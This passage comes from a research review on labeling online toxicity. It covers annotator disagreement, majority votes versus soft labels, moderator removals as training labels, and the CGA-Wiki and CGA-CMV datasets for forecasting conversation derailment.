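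The researchers then reviewed the disagreements over those details in 47 English comments on which the annotators had already agreed about toxicity. Depending on the question, all three annotators had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of comments. After the annotators corrected their mistakes and marked answers that were different but equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. For example, one comment linked the Turkish earthquake to President Erdogan's politics, and its main point could reasonably be read as either harm to Muslim Turks or Erdogan's bad behavior. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible interpretations.

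Many of the apparent disagreements in *ToxiREX* were therefore not real. But the annotators could see one another's answers during the review, which may have made them more willing to accept them. The sample also deliberately excluded disputes over whether a comment was toxic, a yes-or-no question that leaves much less room for two different answers to both be right.

### Identity, politics and experience

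How offensive people find a comment is related to their politics and background, most clearly when the comment is about race. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swear words. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these five (a correlation of −0.51). Conservatives also found them less offensive than liberals did (−0.37). Ratings differed less by the annotators' race, averaging 3.85 out of 5 among Black annotators and 3.59 among white annotators.

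Conservatives were more likely than liberals to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so they did not have a higher threshold for everything. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post, and racist beliefs were again linked to lower ratings of anti-Black posts. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts corresponded better to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low.

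Across a wider range of comments, the average differences between groups are small. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) compared ratings of the same 25,500 news comments from three groups: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control group belonging to neither. The control group was slightly less likely than the LGBTQ group to call a comment toxic and did not differ significantly from the African American group.

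The groups differed more on particular comments than these averages suggest. On about 12% of comments, a minority group's mean rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they nearly cancelled out. Of the comments with gaps this large, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages were identical. However, each group gave only five ratings per comment, so some of the large gaps would have occurred by chance.

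Dutta and colleagues used the same ratings to compare agreement within and between groups. Agreement was 0.24 within the control group, 0.20 within the African American group, and 0.18 between members of different groups. Most of the disagreement was therefore within groups. Recruiting more diverse annotators would add missing views, but it wouldn't produce a single African American or LGBTQ view of each comment.

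Kumar and colleagues also found that, with other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.48 times as high among people who had been targets of toxic comments. They were 1.64 times as high among LGBTQ+ people and 1.84 times as high among people who considered religion very important. A ratio of 1.64 would raise the share of comments a person calls toxic from 29% to about 40%. People who had witnessed abuse of others had lower odds (a ratio of 0.78), perhaps because they had become used to it.

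Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in that survey, which seems to conflict with Sap and colleagues' results. The most likely explanation is that Kumar and colleagues averaged over comments on many subjects, so conservatives' greater tolerance of some comments offset their lower tolerance of others.

### From votes to labels

Suppose five people judge a comment and two call it toxic. A majority vote gives a label of 0, while the soft label, the share of annotators who called it toxic, is 0.4. The table gives both labels for every possible outcome.

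| "Toxic" votes out of five | Majority vote | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 |

A majority vote gives the disputed comment the same label as one that nobody objected to. It also lets a single extra vote change the label from 0 to 1.

That extra vote may depend on who was working that day. If 40% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic, there is a 32% chance that at least three of a random five will do so. About a third of such comments would therefore be labeled 1 and the rest 0, although the same share of readers would call each one toxic. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that the same phrase can be labeled hateful in one sentence and harmless in another merely because different people judged the two sentences. The classifier is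 then trained on contradictory labels.

Soft labels are also unreliable when few people have voted. Arhin and colleagues compare a comment that one of three annotators calls toxic with one that 100 of 1,000 call toxic. The soft labels are 0.33 and 0.10, so the first looks about three times as toxic. But a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 6% to 79% for the first comment and from 8% to 12% for the second, so the first could easily be the less toxic of the two.

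Between 3 and 4,936 annotators labeled each comment in Jigsaw's public dataset, although about 96% of comments had between four and ten. Publishing the number of votes with each label would let developers give less weight to labels based on only a few votes.

Voting can also change how toxic a whole dataset appears. Koshy and colleagues report that in the yes-or-no version of Kumar and colleagues' data, 29% of the individual ratings were "toxic", but the majority vote was "toxic" for only 21% of comments. The share fell because many of the "toxic" ratings came from people whom the other raters outvoted. Voting tends to favor the more common answer, so it will usually make toxicity look rarer on ordinary forums, where most comments are harmless. It would probably have the opposite effect in a dataset where most ratings were "toxic".

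*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that majority votes silence minority views on questions like toxicity. Some direct evidence comes from a dataset that Arhin and colleagues examined, in which white annotators supplied 80% of the labels and Black annotators disagreed with the final label more often than white annotators did (17% against 12%). But the minority can also see less toxicity than the majority. Goyal and colleagues compared an African American group with a control group. Among the comments on which the two groups differed most, the control group judged 7.2% toxic and the African American group 4.5%. A majority vote among people like the control group would have flagged some comments that the African American group thought acceptable.

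### How classifiers handle disputed comments

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether using the votes better improves a classifier. They trained three versions of BERT, an older language model from Google, on the HateXplain labels. One version learned from majority votes, one from soft labels, and one had a separate output for each annotator. All three correctly classified 80% to 83% of the posts with unanimous labels, but only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones.

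The researchers say that roughly 70% of the predictions on disputed posts matched the majority's label. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of at most 58%, which they also measured against the majority's label. The 70% may include predictions that matched none of the annotators. Either figure is less striking than it sounds, because an annotator picked at random would side with the majority 67% of the time. With three annotators, a disputed post that has a majority label must have a two-to-one split.

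Soft labels did not significantly improve accuracy, but every model was graded against the majority vote, which is a poor test of labels meant to preserve the minority's votes. Soft labels did lower the model's confidence in its wrong answers. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", that confidence averaged 0.71 with majority votes, 0.65 with soft labels, and 0.50 with a separate output for each annotator. A moderation team could have a person check comments that the model labels with low confidence.

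### Predicting individual annotators

A more ambitious approach is to predict each annotator's label and combine the predictions only at the end. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this with a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator. They trained it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech. Taking the majority vote of the predicted labels for each post gave an F1 of 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for an otherwise similar model trained on the annotators' majority votes. Results for recognizing emotions in Reddit comments were mixed.

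The clearer benefit was a better measure of uncertainty. When the labels predicted for different annotators differed, the real annotators were more likely to have disagreed too, and this signal was more reliable than an ordinary classifier's confidence. Training took only about 9% longer.

Separate outputs for each annotator worked less well for Muhumuza and colleagues, giving them their lowest accuracy on disputed posts. A likely reason is that they had too little data per person. Some of their 106 annotators had labeled only about 50 of the training posts, whereas the annotators of the Gab posts had labeled about 4,800 each on average. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also had trouble with the emotion data when annotators had contributed few labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) suggests clustering annotators by how much they agree, which should leave more data for each output.

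*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide whose opinions count. A moderator specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally among several ethnic groups. The program draws matching people from the dataset's annotators, predicts how each would rate the comment, and averages their ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

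Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries of annotators for a toxicity classifier. Their juries contained 2.9 times as many non-white people as the dataset would have supplied by default, and this changed 14% of the classifications. That figure shows only how often the choice of jury mattered, because nothing in the data could establish which jury was right. The jury-based classifier's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier, and its error in predicting their combined rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41.

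Gordon and several of the same colleagues had earlier developed disagreement deconvolution, a method for testing classifiers. It estimates how consistently people answer, removes the random part of their disagreement, and compares the classifier with individuals' stable opinions instead of the majority vote. *Jury Learning* reports that this lowered a toxicity classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, so a classifier may predict majority votes very well and still contradict many individual readers. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because no single answer can match the opinions of people who disagree.

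Kumar and colleagues tried a simpler method, leaving Perspective's scores unchanged and choosing a different threshold for each person. Accuracy rose by 86% on average, compared with 22% when they chose a threshold for each demographic group. This again suggests that people within a group differ a great deal. However, each person had rated only about 20 comments, so part of the individual gain may be chance. Koshy and colleagues note that demographic information also added little to jury learning's predictions once the program had the annotator's identity as an input.

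### The case for a single standard

Personal thresholds make sense for a filter that hides comments from one reader. A forum that deletes a comment deletes it for everybody, so it needs one decision, and its members need to be able to predict it. A ChangeMyView moderator told Koshy and colleagues that people of every political persuasion have to feel the rules are fair and consistent, or "they don't participate". If similar comments were kept or deleted depending on who reviewed them, members would struggle to learn the rules.

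Some of the disagreement in research datasets may also come from vague questions. Kumar and colleagues didn't clearly define toxicity for their raters, because they wanted to know what the word meant to different people. A forum can publish a rule with examples and ask annotators to apply it whether or not they like it. These labels would depend more on whether a comment breaks the rule and less on the annotator's taste.

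Majority voting does not guarantee a single standard, however, because different people vote on different comments. Moderators on the same team also sometimes decide differently when each works alone. Koshy and colleagues built Venire to make moderators' decisions more consistent. The program predicts how each moderator would rule on a reported comment and recommends a vote by several moderators when it predicts disagreement.

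In a simulation with Kumar and colleagues' ratings, sending just over 30% of comments to panels produced decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. In a more realistic test, in which 34 crowdworkers applied ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness and hostility, about 60% of comments needed a panel. The program identified the divisive comments with 62% accuracy, the same as the crowdworkers when they were asked to guess how others would vote. Venire uses disagreement to identify hard cases, but the forum still makes one decision for each comment.

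### Whether voting erases mild hostility

Majority voting could be a particular problem for forecasting derailment. The comments that precede a personal attack are rarely outright insults. If they are hostile at all, they are more likely to be sarcastic, impatient or accusatory, and annotators may well disagree about them. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, some of the widest disagreement was over a tweet that accuses the other person of wanting handouts and continues, "I presume you believe only blacks were slaves?" If two of five annotators call a comment like this toxic, a majority vote gives it the same label as a friendly one, and a classifier trained on such labels learns to ignore the difference.

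The yes-or-no version of the data discards mild hostility before the vote, because it counts "slightly toxic" as not toxic. A comment that all five annotators found slightly toxic gets a label of 0, and its soft label would also be 0. A soft label helps only if some annotators voted "toxic".

None of these studies checked what happened later in the conversations, so the claim that voting removes early warning signs is an inference. Disputed comments may not be hostile, since people also disagree about politics, dialect and swearing. A classifier that gave all disputed comments higher scores might therefore raise more false alarms without catching more attacks. CGA-Wiki can't show how common disputed comments are before an attack, because its builders relied on unanimous judgements and left out many doubtful cases.

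Researchers could test whether majority voting weakens forecasts by training two detectors on the same ratings, one with majority votes and one with soft labels. Both would then score comments that came before an attack and comparable comments from conversations that stayed civil. If the soft-label detector separated the two groups better, voting would be part of the reason that detectors forecast poorly. It can't be the whole reason, because Wulczyn and colleagues' best classifier and Perspective were both trained on the share of annotators who objected to a comment, so majority voting can't explain any early signs of trouble that they miss.

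## Moderators' removals as training labels

Researchers can reuse forum moderators' routine decisions as labels, treating removed comments as violations and the comments left up as acceptable. Removals are plentiful. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, collected 4.6 million of them from Reddit in ten months, whereas Wulczyn and colleagues' crowdworkers labeled about 116,000 Wikipedia comments. CGA-CMV, the larger of the two main datasets for forecasting derailment, also takes its labels from moderators' removals. However, moderators remove comments for many reasons besides rudeness, and they may leave a rude comment up only because none of them saw it.

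### How a removal becomes a label

Reddit consists of separate forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Moderators may find rule-breaking comments by chance, but more often they review comments that users have reported or an automatic filter has flagged. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, note that some rule-breaking comments stay up indefinitely because no moderator reviews them. Whether an insult becomes a labeled violation therefore depends partly on who read it and whether they reported it.

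The moderator then decides whether the comment breaks a rule, usually alone. Koshy and colleagues cite two studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large discussion subreddits. Two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in one study and 23% in the other. Their judgements differed from what had originally happened to the comments 26% to 28% of the time. This rate is probably higher than the disagreement between moderators because some of the comments had stayed up without anyone reviewing them. A removal also records only one decision, so it doesn't show how close the case was, whereas ten crowdworkers' votes would.

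Moderators who remove a comment often remove the replies as well, reasoning that people tend to respond badly to a bad comment. They call such replies "children of the poisoned tree". Chandrasekharan and colleagues discarded about 1.05 million of these replies, or 23% of the removals they had collected. Otherwise their dataset would have labeled many polite objections to insults as violations.

Researchers also have to recover the text, because Reddit replaces a removed comment with the word "removed". Chandrasekharan and colleagues saved comments as they appeared and checked 24 hours later which were gone. They could exclude comments that users had deleted, because Reddit marks those "deleted". But a comment that moderators removed after more than 24 hours counted as acceptable.

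In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) searched for replies in which a moderator explained a removal by citing a rule's number or quoting its text, then looked for the removed comment in an archive of Reddit. They recovered about 20,000 comments, but another 21,000 were missing. The missing text matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster reads only the comments before the attack. The researchers also released the conversations with missing comments as data for forecasting.

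Automatic filters also remove comments. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a program that moderators can set up to catch comments containing certain words or links. Some subreddits let it remove everything it catches, while others have a person review the comments first. Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't tell its removals from human ones in their data. A classifier trained on such data can predict some removals just by learning the filter's word list, which may make it look better at recognizing violations than it is.

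### What classifiers learn from removals

Chandrasekharan and colleagues used removals to study which norms Reddit's moderators enforce. They trained one classifier for each of 100 large subreddits, using equal numbers of comments that its moderators had removed and left up. The average F1 was 71.4%, about five points above the score for predicting removal every time. Each classifier was therefore fairly weak, but the researchers were mainly interested in where the classifiers agreed.

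They ran all 100 classifiers on 2.8 million removed comments, in effect asking whether each subreddit would have removed comments posted on the others. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers gave similar answers, sorted the comments into topics by computer, and had three people work out which norm each topic represented. This produced norms at three levels:

| Level | Where the classifiers predicted removal | Examples of violations |
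|---|---|---|
| Macro (8 norms) | Nearly all 100 subreddits | Personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, abuse of moderators |
| Meso (21 norms) | Some groups of subreddits | Jokes and sarcasm, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks |
| Micro (15 norms) | A single subreddit | High-school science theories on r/askscience |

Personal attacks are unwelcome almost everywhere, so removals may help researchers study derailment, but many removed comments are harmless or even friendly. In one group of 43 subreddits, the violations included excessive hedging, such as "maybe that is how you interpreted it", but Zhang and colleagues associated hedging with conversations that stay civil. A classifier trained on every removal from those subreddits could therefore learn to treat hedging as a sign of derailment.

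The three coders inferred these norms without knowing why moderators had removed any particular comment and without seeing the surrounding conversation. They could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. Some of the odder norms may come from classifier errors or from reasons that are clear only in context.

The data from Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues require less of this guesswork because each removal comes with the rule that a moderator cited. They cover more than 3,200 subreddits, and each removed comment is paired with up to two conversations that had no removals and came from the same post. Only 55% of the removed comments broke rules on incivility or hate speech, while the rest broke rules on matters such as spam, formatting or staying on topic. Perspective's toxicity scores missed 42% of the violations, partly because Jigsaw never designed the tool to catch advertisements or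 badly formatted posts.

Adding the subreddit's name to a classifier's input improved its results for every type of violation, and raised F1 for incivility by eight points. Some of the improvement came from learning how subreddits organize their rules and which ones moderators tend to cite, rather than how people behave. In one example, a commenter on r/classicwow called someone a "stupid idiot". A classifier given only the comment labeled it harassment, but the moderator had cited a civility rule that also banned harassment. The subreddit had no separate harassment rule, and the classifier that was also given the subreddit's name gave the expected label. Adding the name corrected 154 mistaken harassment labels, 106 of them on comments that moderators had removed for incivility.

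The earlier conversation helped to identify formatting and content violations but made little difference for incivility and harassment. Incivility and harassment did tend to come later in a conversation, whereas about half of the spam was in the original post or a direct reply to it. A program has little chance of forecasting a violation in the first comment, so removals for hostility suit forecasting better than removals in general.

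Moderation tools also use classifiers trained on removals. Koshy and colleagues describe Crossmod, a 2019 tool whose models predict whether particular Reddit communities would remove a comment. Such a tool can flag comments for moderators to review. Later removals would then depend partly on what it flagged, so a new classifier trained on those removals could miss the same kinds of comments as the old one.

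### When a missed violation counts as civil

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments break a rule and that moderators remove 60 of them without making any wrongful removals:

| | Moderators removed it | Moderators left it up |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 60 | 40 |
| Follows the rule | 0 | 900 |

Suppose 100 comments violate the rules and moderators remove 60 of them. A perfect detector flags all 100. If researchers treat removals as the correct labels, 40 of those flags count as false positives, so the detector has 60% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 75%. A worse detector that flags only the 60 removed comments scores 100% on all three measures, although it misses 40% of the violations.

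This is a version of the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases that person, so the outcome is missing for jailed defendants. Moderation data can be more misleading, because a comment that nobody reviewed gets the same label as one that a moderator read and approved, rather than being marked as missing. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) calls such comments "unremoved", which is more accurate than calling them civil.

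Balancing a dataset makes the problem less visible. In the example, 40 of the 940 unremoved comments (4.3%) are violations. If researchers tested the perfect detector on the 60 removed comments and 60 random unremoved ones, only two or three of the unremoved ones would be violations. The detector's measured precision would be about 96%, though the detector is the same. Balanced data are also less harmful for training than the 60% figure suggests, since nearly 96% of the comments labeled acceptable are in fact acceptable.

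The few wrong labels can still do damage if moderators systematically miss one kind of violation. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* expresses this with a propensity score, which here is the probability that moderators remove a comment given that it breaks a rule:

e(x) = P(removed | x, breaks the rule)

The x stands for the comment's features. If moderators never remove acceptable comments, it follows that

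P(removed | x) = e(x) × P(breaks the rule | x)

A classifier trained on removals learns the probability that moderators remove a comment, which depends on both whether the comment breaks the rule and whether moderators catch it. Suppose that an open insult has a 95% chance of breaking the rule and a sarcastic jab has a 60% chance, and that moderators catch 80% of the insults that break it but only 10% of the jabs that do. The probability of removal is then 76% for the insult and 6% for the jab. The insult is 1.6 times as likely to break the rule, but nearly 13 times as likely to be removed. A classifier that learned these probabilities would treat the jab as almost harmless, which would be a serious weakness in an early-warning system that needs to detect mild hostility.

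### How much moderators miss

Park, Seering and Bernstein estimated how many violations Reddit's moderators leave up. They trained classifiers on removals from 97 large subreddits and flagged any comment that at least 80 of the 97 classifiers would have removed. Crowdworkers then checked a sample of the flagged comments against the eight macro norms. Only about one in five was a violation, so even when most of the classifiers agreed, they were usually wrong about the comments still online. The researchers had deliberately chosen a low threshold to miss very few violations. One of them checked a sample of unflagged comments and found violations in about 1%.

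On r/videos, for example, the classifiers flagged about 25% of unremoved comments, and about a fifth of these were violations, or 5% of all unremoved comments. Of the remaining 75%, 1% were also violations, which adds 0.75 points and brings the estimate to nearly 6%. The researchers repeated such calculations on 1,000 random resamples of the data to measure the uncertainty.

Across all 97 subreddits, 6.25% of unremoved comments were violations in 2016–17 (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%), compared with 4.28% in December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). Moderators removed 4.9% of all violations in 2016–17 and 10.5% in December 2020. At the 2020 rate, a detector that perfectly identified violations among all comments would have a precision of about 11% if removals were used as the correct labels.

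Removal rates also varied by type of violation, so the violations that moderators removed were not a representative sample of all violations. In 2016–17, moderators removed 35% of comments with pornographic links and 26% of those that abused or criticized moderators, but only about 4% of those with misogynistic or vulgar slurs. Pornographic links may be easier for automatic filters to catch.

Not every unremoved violation was an oversight, however. The eight norms are common to most large subreddits, but individual subreddits may allow some of the behavior, and moderators of a political forum may knowingly tolerate inflammatory remarks. Leaving out the political and adult subreddits lowered the 2016–17 estimate only to 5.26%, so these differences probably explain a minority of the cases. The crowdworkers also saw each comment alone and would have missed violations that depended on context,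 which lowers the estimate.

### How researchers built CGA-CMV

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil avoided some of these problems by using only removals under ChangeMyView's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", so a removed joke or advertisement doesn't count as a derailment. They chose the subreddit partly because it has this rule, and partly because its moderators post standardized messages and its discussions are generally civil.

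The dataset contains conversations in which moderators removed a comment under Rule 2, but only if the comment's author had already taken part in the conversation. This excludes strangers who arrive only to insult someone. Each of these conversations is paired with one of similar length that responds to the same top-level post and had no such removal, so a program can't do well merely by learning that long threads or arguments about abortion often turn nasty. The post itself isn't part of the data.

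The original dataset had 6,842 conversations in 3,421 pairs. Tran and colleagues extended the collection period to 2022 and reported 19,578 conversations. They also dropped any conversation containing a comment that its author had deleted or that had disappeared for reasons other than Rule 2, since the remaining text was no longer what the participants had read. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) also gives 19,578, but *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) gives 20,576. Comparing results therefore requires checking which version each paper used.

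No annotators checked the other comments, so the comments before a removal may already be hostile. A program can then get credit for a forecast when it has only detected an earlier insult. Conversations labeled civil may also contain attacks that moderators missed, which would make some forecasters look worse than they are.

Reddit-wide figures give a rough idea of the possible size of the second effect. About 62% of the unremoved violations in December 2020 were personal attacks, so attacks made up roughly 2.7% of unremoved comments. If they were spread evenly, about 15% of six-comment conversations would contain at least one. The true figure for CGA-CMV could be quite different, because insults cluster in the same conversations and ChangeMyView may be stricter than other subreddits.

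Even if 15% of the conversations labeled civil really contained an attack, the labeling errors would not explain most of Gemma 2's false alarms. The model triggered on 76% of the conversations labeled as derailing and 34% of those labeled civil. If it also caught 76% of the mislabeled attacks in time, about 11 of its 34 false alarms per 100 conversations labeled civil would have been correct. The other 23 would have come from the 85 conversations that really were civil, so correcting the labels would lower the false positive rate from 34% to 27%.

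### The case for using removals

Removals have an advantage over crowdworkers' labels because they show what a community acted on while the discussion was happening. Tran and colleagues concentrate on CGA-CMV for this reason. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil were also concerned that CGA-Wiki's strict labels might not match the behavior that moderators care about. A crowdworker can recognize an insult but may not know what a forum's regular members consider unacceptable.

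Using removals as labels can also preserve a more realistic range of conversations. CGA-Wiki excludes conversations with rude comments before the final one, and Kim and colleagues point out that this leaves few examples of people getting heated and then calming down. CGA-CMV can include a conversation in which somebody is rude, the moderators leave the comment up and the participants return to the argument. Its label would be civil despite the rude comment, which is reasonable for predicting when moderators will need to step in but wrong for finding every attack.

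Removals are therefore good labels for predicting what moderators will do, but weaker ones for predicting how participants will treat one another. A forecaster trained on CGA-CMV learns a mixture of moderators' and participants' behavior. If moderators calm a discussion down before anyone breaks Rule 2, it will be labeled civil, even if it might have gone badly without them.

Researchers could miss fewer attacks by checking the unremoved comments against Rule 2. Language models could do the first pass, but people would still have to review the flagged comments. If unremoved attacks make up about 3% of comments, a model with the 4% to 9% false alarm rate that Chou and colleagues found on Bluesky would flag more harmless comments than real attacks.

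## Early signs of a personal attack, and what toxicity scores miss

Zhang and colleagues built CGA-Wiki to find out whether the first two comments of a civil conversation contain signs of a later personal attack. They also found that Perspective's toxicity scores forecast the attacks better than chance. It is harder to tell how well the scores would do on a live forum, because the researchers had also used Perspective to choose the conversations.

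### How Zhang and colleagues built CGA-Wiki

The researchers reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the editing history of Wikipedia's talk pages. Attacks are rare there, so they used Perspective to narrow the search. A conversation became a candidate for derailment if its third comment or a later one scored at least 0.6 for toxicity and every earlier comment scored below 0.4. A conversation whose comments all scored below 0.4 became a candidate for staying civil.

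Many of the comments that Perspective scored as highly toxic were not personal attacks. Some were sarcastic or self-deprecating, or contained swearing among people who were getting on well. Others were toxic but attacked nobody in the conversation, such as "Wikipedia SUCKS!" The researchers checked an initial set of conversations by hand and found 232 that ended in a personal attack. They used some of these to instruct and test crowdworkers.

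Three crowdworkers then read each of 3,218 further candidates and said whether the last comment was a personal attack on someone else in the conversation. The researchers kept only the 435 conversations (14%) on which all three said yes, because a majority vote let in too many ambiguous comments. For example, one editor wrote that Wikipedia must document things "however ridiculous we find them", which could be an insult or a statement of policy.

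Crowdworkers also checked that the comments before each attack, and all comments in the conversations without an attack, were civil. This check removed another 30 pairs of conversations.

Each pair consists of a derailing conversation and a civil one from the same talk page, as close together in time as possible. As in CGA-CMV, the pairing stops a program from doing well just by recognizing the topic. The dataset originally had 1,270 conversations, or 635 pairs, with an average length of 4.6 comments. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later used the same procedure to expand it to 4,188 conversations, to get more data for training CRAFT, a program that updates its forecast after every comment. They focused on conversations with at least four comments before the attack.

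These strict rules make the labels reliable, but they limit the data to attacks blatant enough for both Perspective and three strangers to recognize. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed subtler attacks.

### Politeness and types of prompt

The researchers studied how people phrased their opening comments, because they didn't expect to find insults there. They used two groups of features, politeness strategies and prompt types.

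Politeness strategies are ways of making a comment easier for the other person to accept. Some of them build rapport, such as greeting people, thanking them or saying "please". Others put less pressure on the reader, mainly by hedging ("I think", "it seems"). The researchers also looked for signs of bluntness, including direct questions and sentences that begin with "you" or "your". A program found these by searching for patterns in the grammar of each sentence, which gave 19 features per comment.

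Prompt types group comments by the replies they tend to receive. The researchers found them in four steps, using a separate collection of talk-page conversations:

1. A program broke comments into recurring phrasings that don't depend on the topic, such as "let me know" or "is not talking about".
2. It recorded which phrasings appeared together in replies. It then compressed this table with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that turns each phrasing into a short list of numbers. Phrasings that occur in similar replies get similar numbers.
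3. It gave each phrasing a second list of numbers, on the same scale, based on the replies that comments containing it had received.
4. It sorted the phrasings into six clusters using the second list. A new comment belongs to the cluster closest to the average of its phrasings.

The researchers read examples from each cluster and named the clusters factual check, moderation, coordination, casual remark, action statement and opinion. For example, "Feel free to correct my mistake" is a coordination prompt, and "I don't see how this is relevant" is a factual check.

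Conversations were more likely to derail if they began with a direct question, a factual check or a sentence starting with "you". They were more likely to stay civil if the first comment contained a greeting, thanks or a hedge, offered or asked for help with the editing, or presented something as an opinion. The evidence is weaker for factual checks, thanks, opinions and one of the measures of hedging, which were no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of features they had tested.

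First replies in conversations that later derailed contained more second-person pronouns, while those in conversations that stayed civil more often had sentences beginning with "I" or "we".

The future attacker's conversation partner sometimes showed these signs too. When the attacker started the conversation, the other editor's reply tended to contain "you" more often than replies in civil conversations did. That editor may have been pushing back against a hint of aggression, and perhaps making things worse. When the other editor started the conversation, the opening comment looked more like one from a civil conversation, and the signs became clearer once the attacker replied.

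All of these are correlations. An editor who already dislikes a colleague may both skip the greeting and lose their temper later, in which case adding "hello" would not prevent the outburst. Zhang and colleagues note that finding out what causes derailment would require randomized experiments.

### Toxicity scores compared with politeness

For each pair, the researchers used a logistic regression model to predict which conversation would derail, based on the first two comments of both. They always tested the model on talk pages that were not in its training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

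| Information taken from the first two comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and whether they were anonymous | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| All words | 56.7% |
| Prompt types | 59.2% |
| Politeness strategies | 60.5% |
| Perspective's toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Pragmatic features (politeness and prompt types) | 61.6% |
| Pragmatic features and toxicity scores | 64.9% |
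| Human judgement, on 100 pairs | 72.0% |

With 635 pairs, the margin of error on these accuracies is about four percentage points, so the toxicity scores' lead over guessing is very unlikely to be luck. The pragmatic features got only about seven more pairs right than the toxicity scores did, far too few to say that either is better. *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations* (Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury, 2020) reports 58.6% accuracy for a similar set of politeness and prompt features on the same dataset. Adding the strength of the most positive and negative words in each comment raised this to 60.5%.

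Combining the two kinds of information got about 28 more pairs right than using toxicity scores alone, which suggests that each contains something the other lacks. Combining them would be sensible for anyone who already had Perspective's scores.

The human figure is less precise because it comes from only 100 pairs, drawn from the set that the researchers had checked by hand. Three volunteers voted on each pair. Given the margin of error, human accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 81%, so people may be much better than the best program or no better at all. The program with pragmatic features was right on 80% of the pairs that people got right, well above its overall accuracy. People and the program may use some of the same cues, or these pairs may have been easier.

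Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test on the 282 pairs in which the attack came after the fourth comment. The pragmatic features reached 67.4%, while the methods based on words alone fell to chance. The pragmatic features were therefore picking up more than a quarrel about to break out in the next comment. The researchers give no result for toxicity scores on these pairs. If those scores had also fallen to chance, that would have been good evidence that they detect only hostility that is about to turn into an attack.

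### Which way the comparison is biased

Perspective had unfair advantages. Its developers trained it on many labeled comments from Wikipedia talk pages, the same kind of text as in the test, while the pragmatic program had only the 635 pairs to learn from. Zhang and colleagues call the comparison "perhaps unfair" to their own features.

The study also used Perspective to select the attacks, so the dataset contains only attacks that Perspective could detect. This would favor the toxicity scores if people who make blatant attacks are also more openly irritable beforehand. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

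The selection also lowered Perspective's performance, probably by a good deal. A conversation entered the dataset only if every comment before the attack had scored below 0.4, so the scores had to separate comments that Perspective had already rated fairly harmless. On a live forum, some conversations start with an insult, and those would be the easiest for a toxicity classifier to predict. The filters removed nearly all such openings, though one derailing conversation that Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury reproduce has an obvious sexist insult in its second comment.

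The study can't show which of these biases was larger, but it does show that small differences among low toxicity scores contain some information about what will happen later. A moderator using Perspective normally would not have benefited from this information, because its documentation recommends thresholds of 0.7 or higher, which would have triggered almost no alerts before the attacks. The 60.5% comes from a program trained on derailment labels to interpret the scores.

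The task was also easier than real forecasting. The program only had to pick the one conversation in each pair that would derail, whereas a moderator has to judge each conversation separately.

### Toxicity scores in longer conversations and on Twitter

Toxicity scores did worse in the newest test on CGA-Wiki. Litchiowong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, used toxic-bert, another toxicity classifier, to score the 652 conversations that had at least ten turns. A program then predicted derailment from the average score, the highest score and the trend over the first 60% of each conversation. Its AUC was 0.539, where guessing gives 0.5. With this many conversations, a result that close to 0.5 could easily be chance.

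An AUC is roughly comparable to accuracy on pairs, such as Zhang and colleagues' 60.5%. Litchiowong's lower figure may mean that toxicity scores are weak predictors of attacks that are still some way off. But Litchiowong also used a different classifier, and averaging over many comments may hide what two individual comments would show.

Other features raised the AUC to 0.628 at best. Most of the gain came from measuring whether the sentiment of each turn was becoming more similar to that of the turn before. Litchiowong concludes that this is still not good enough to forecast individual conversations reliably. The test was also somewhat easier than live forecasting, because nobody knows when a live conversation has reached 60% of its length.

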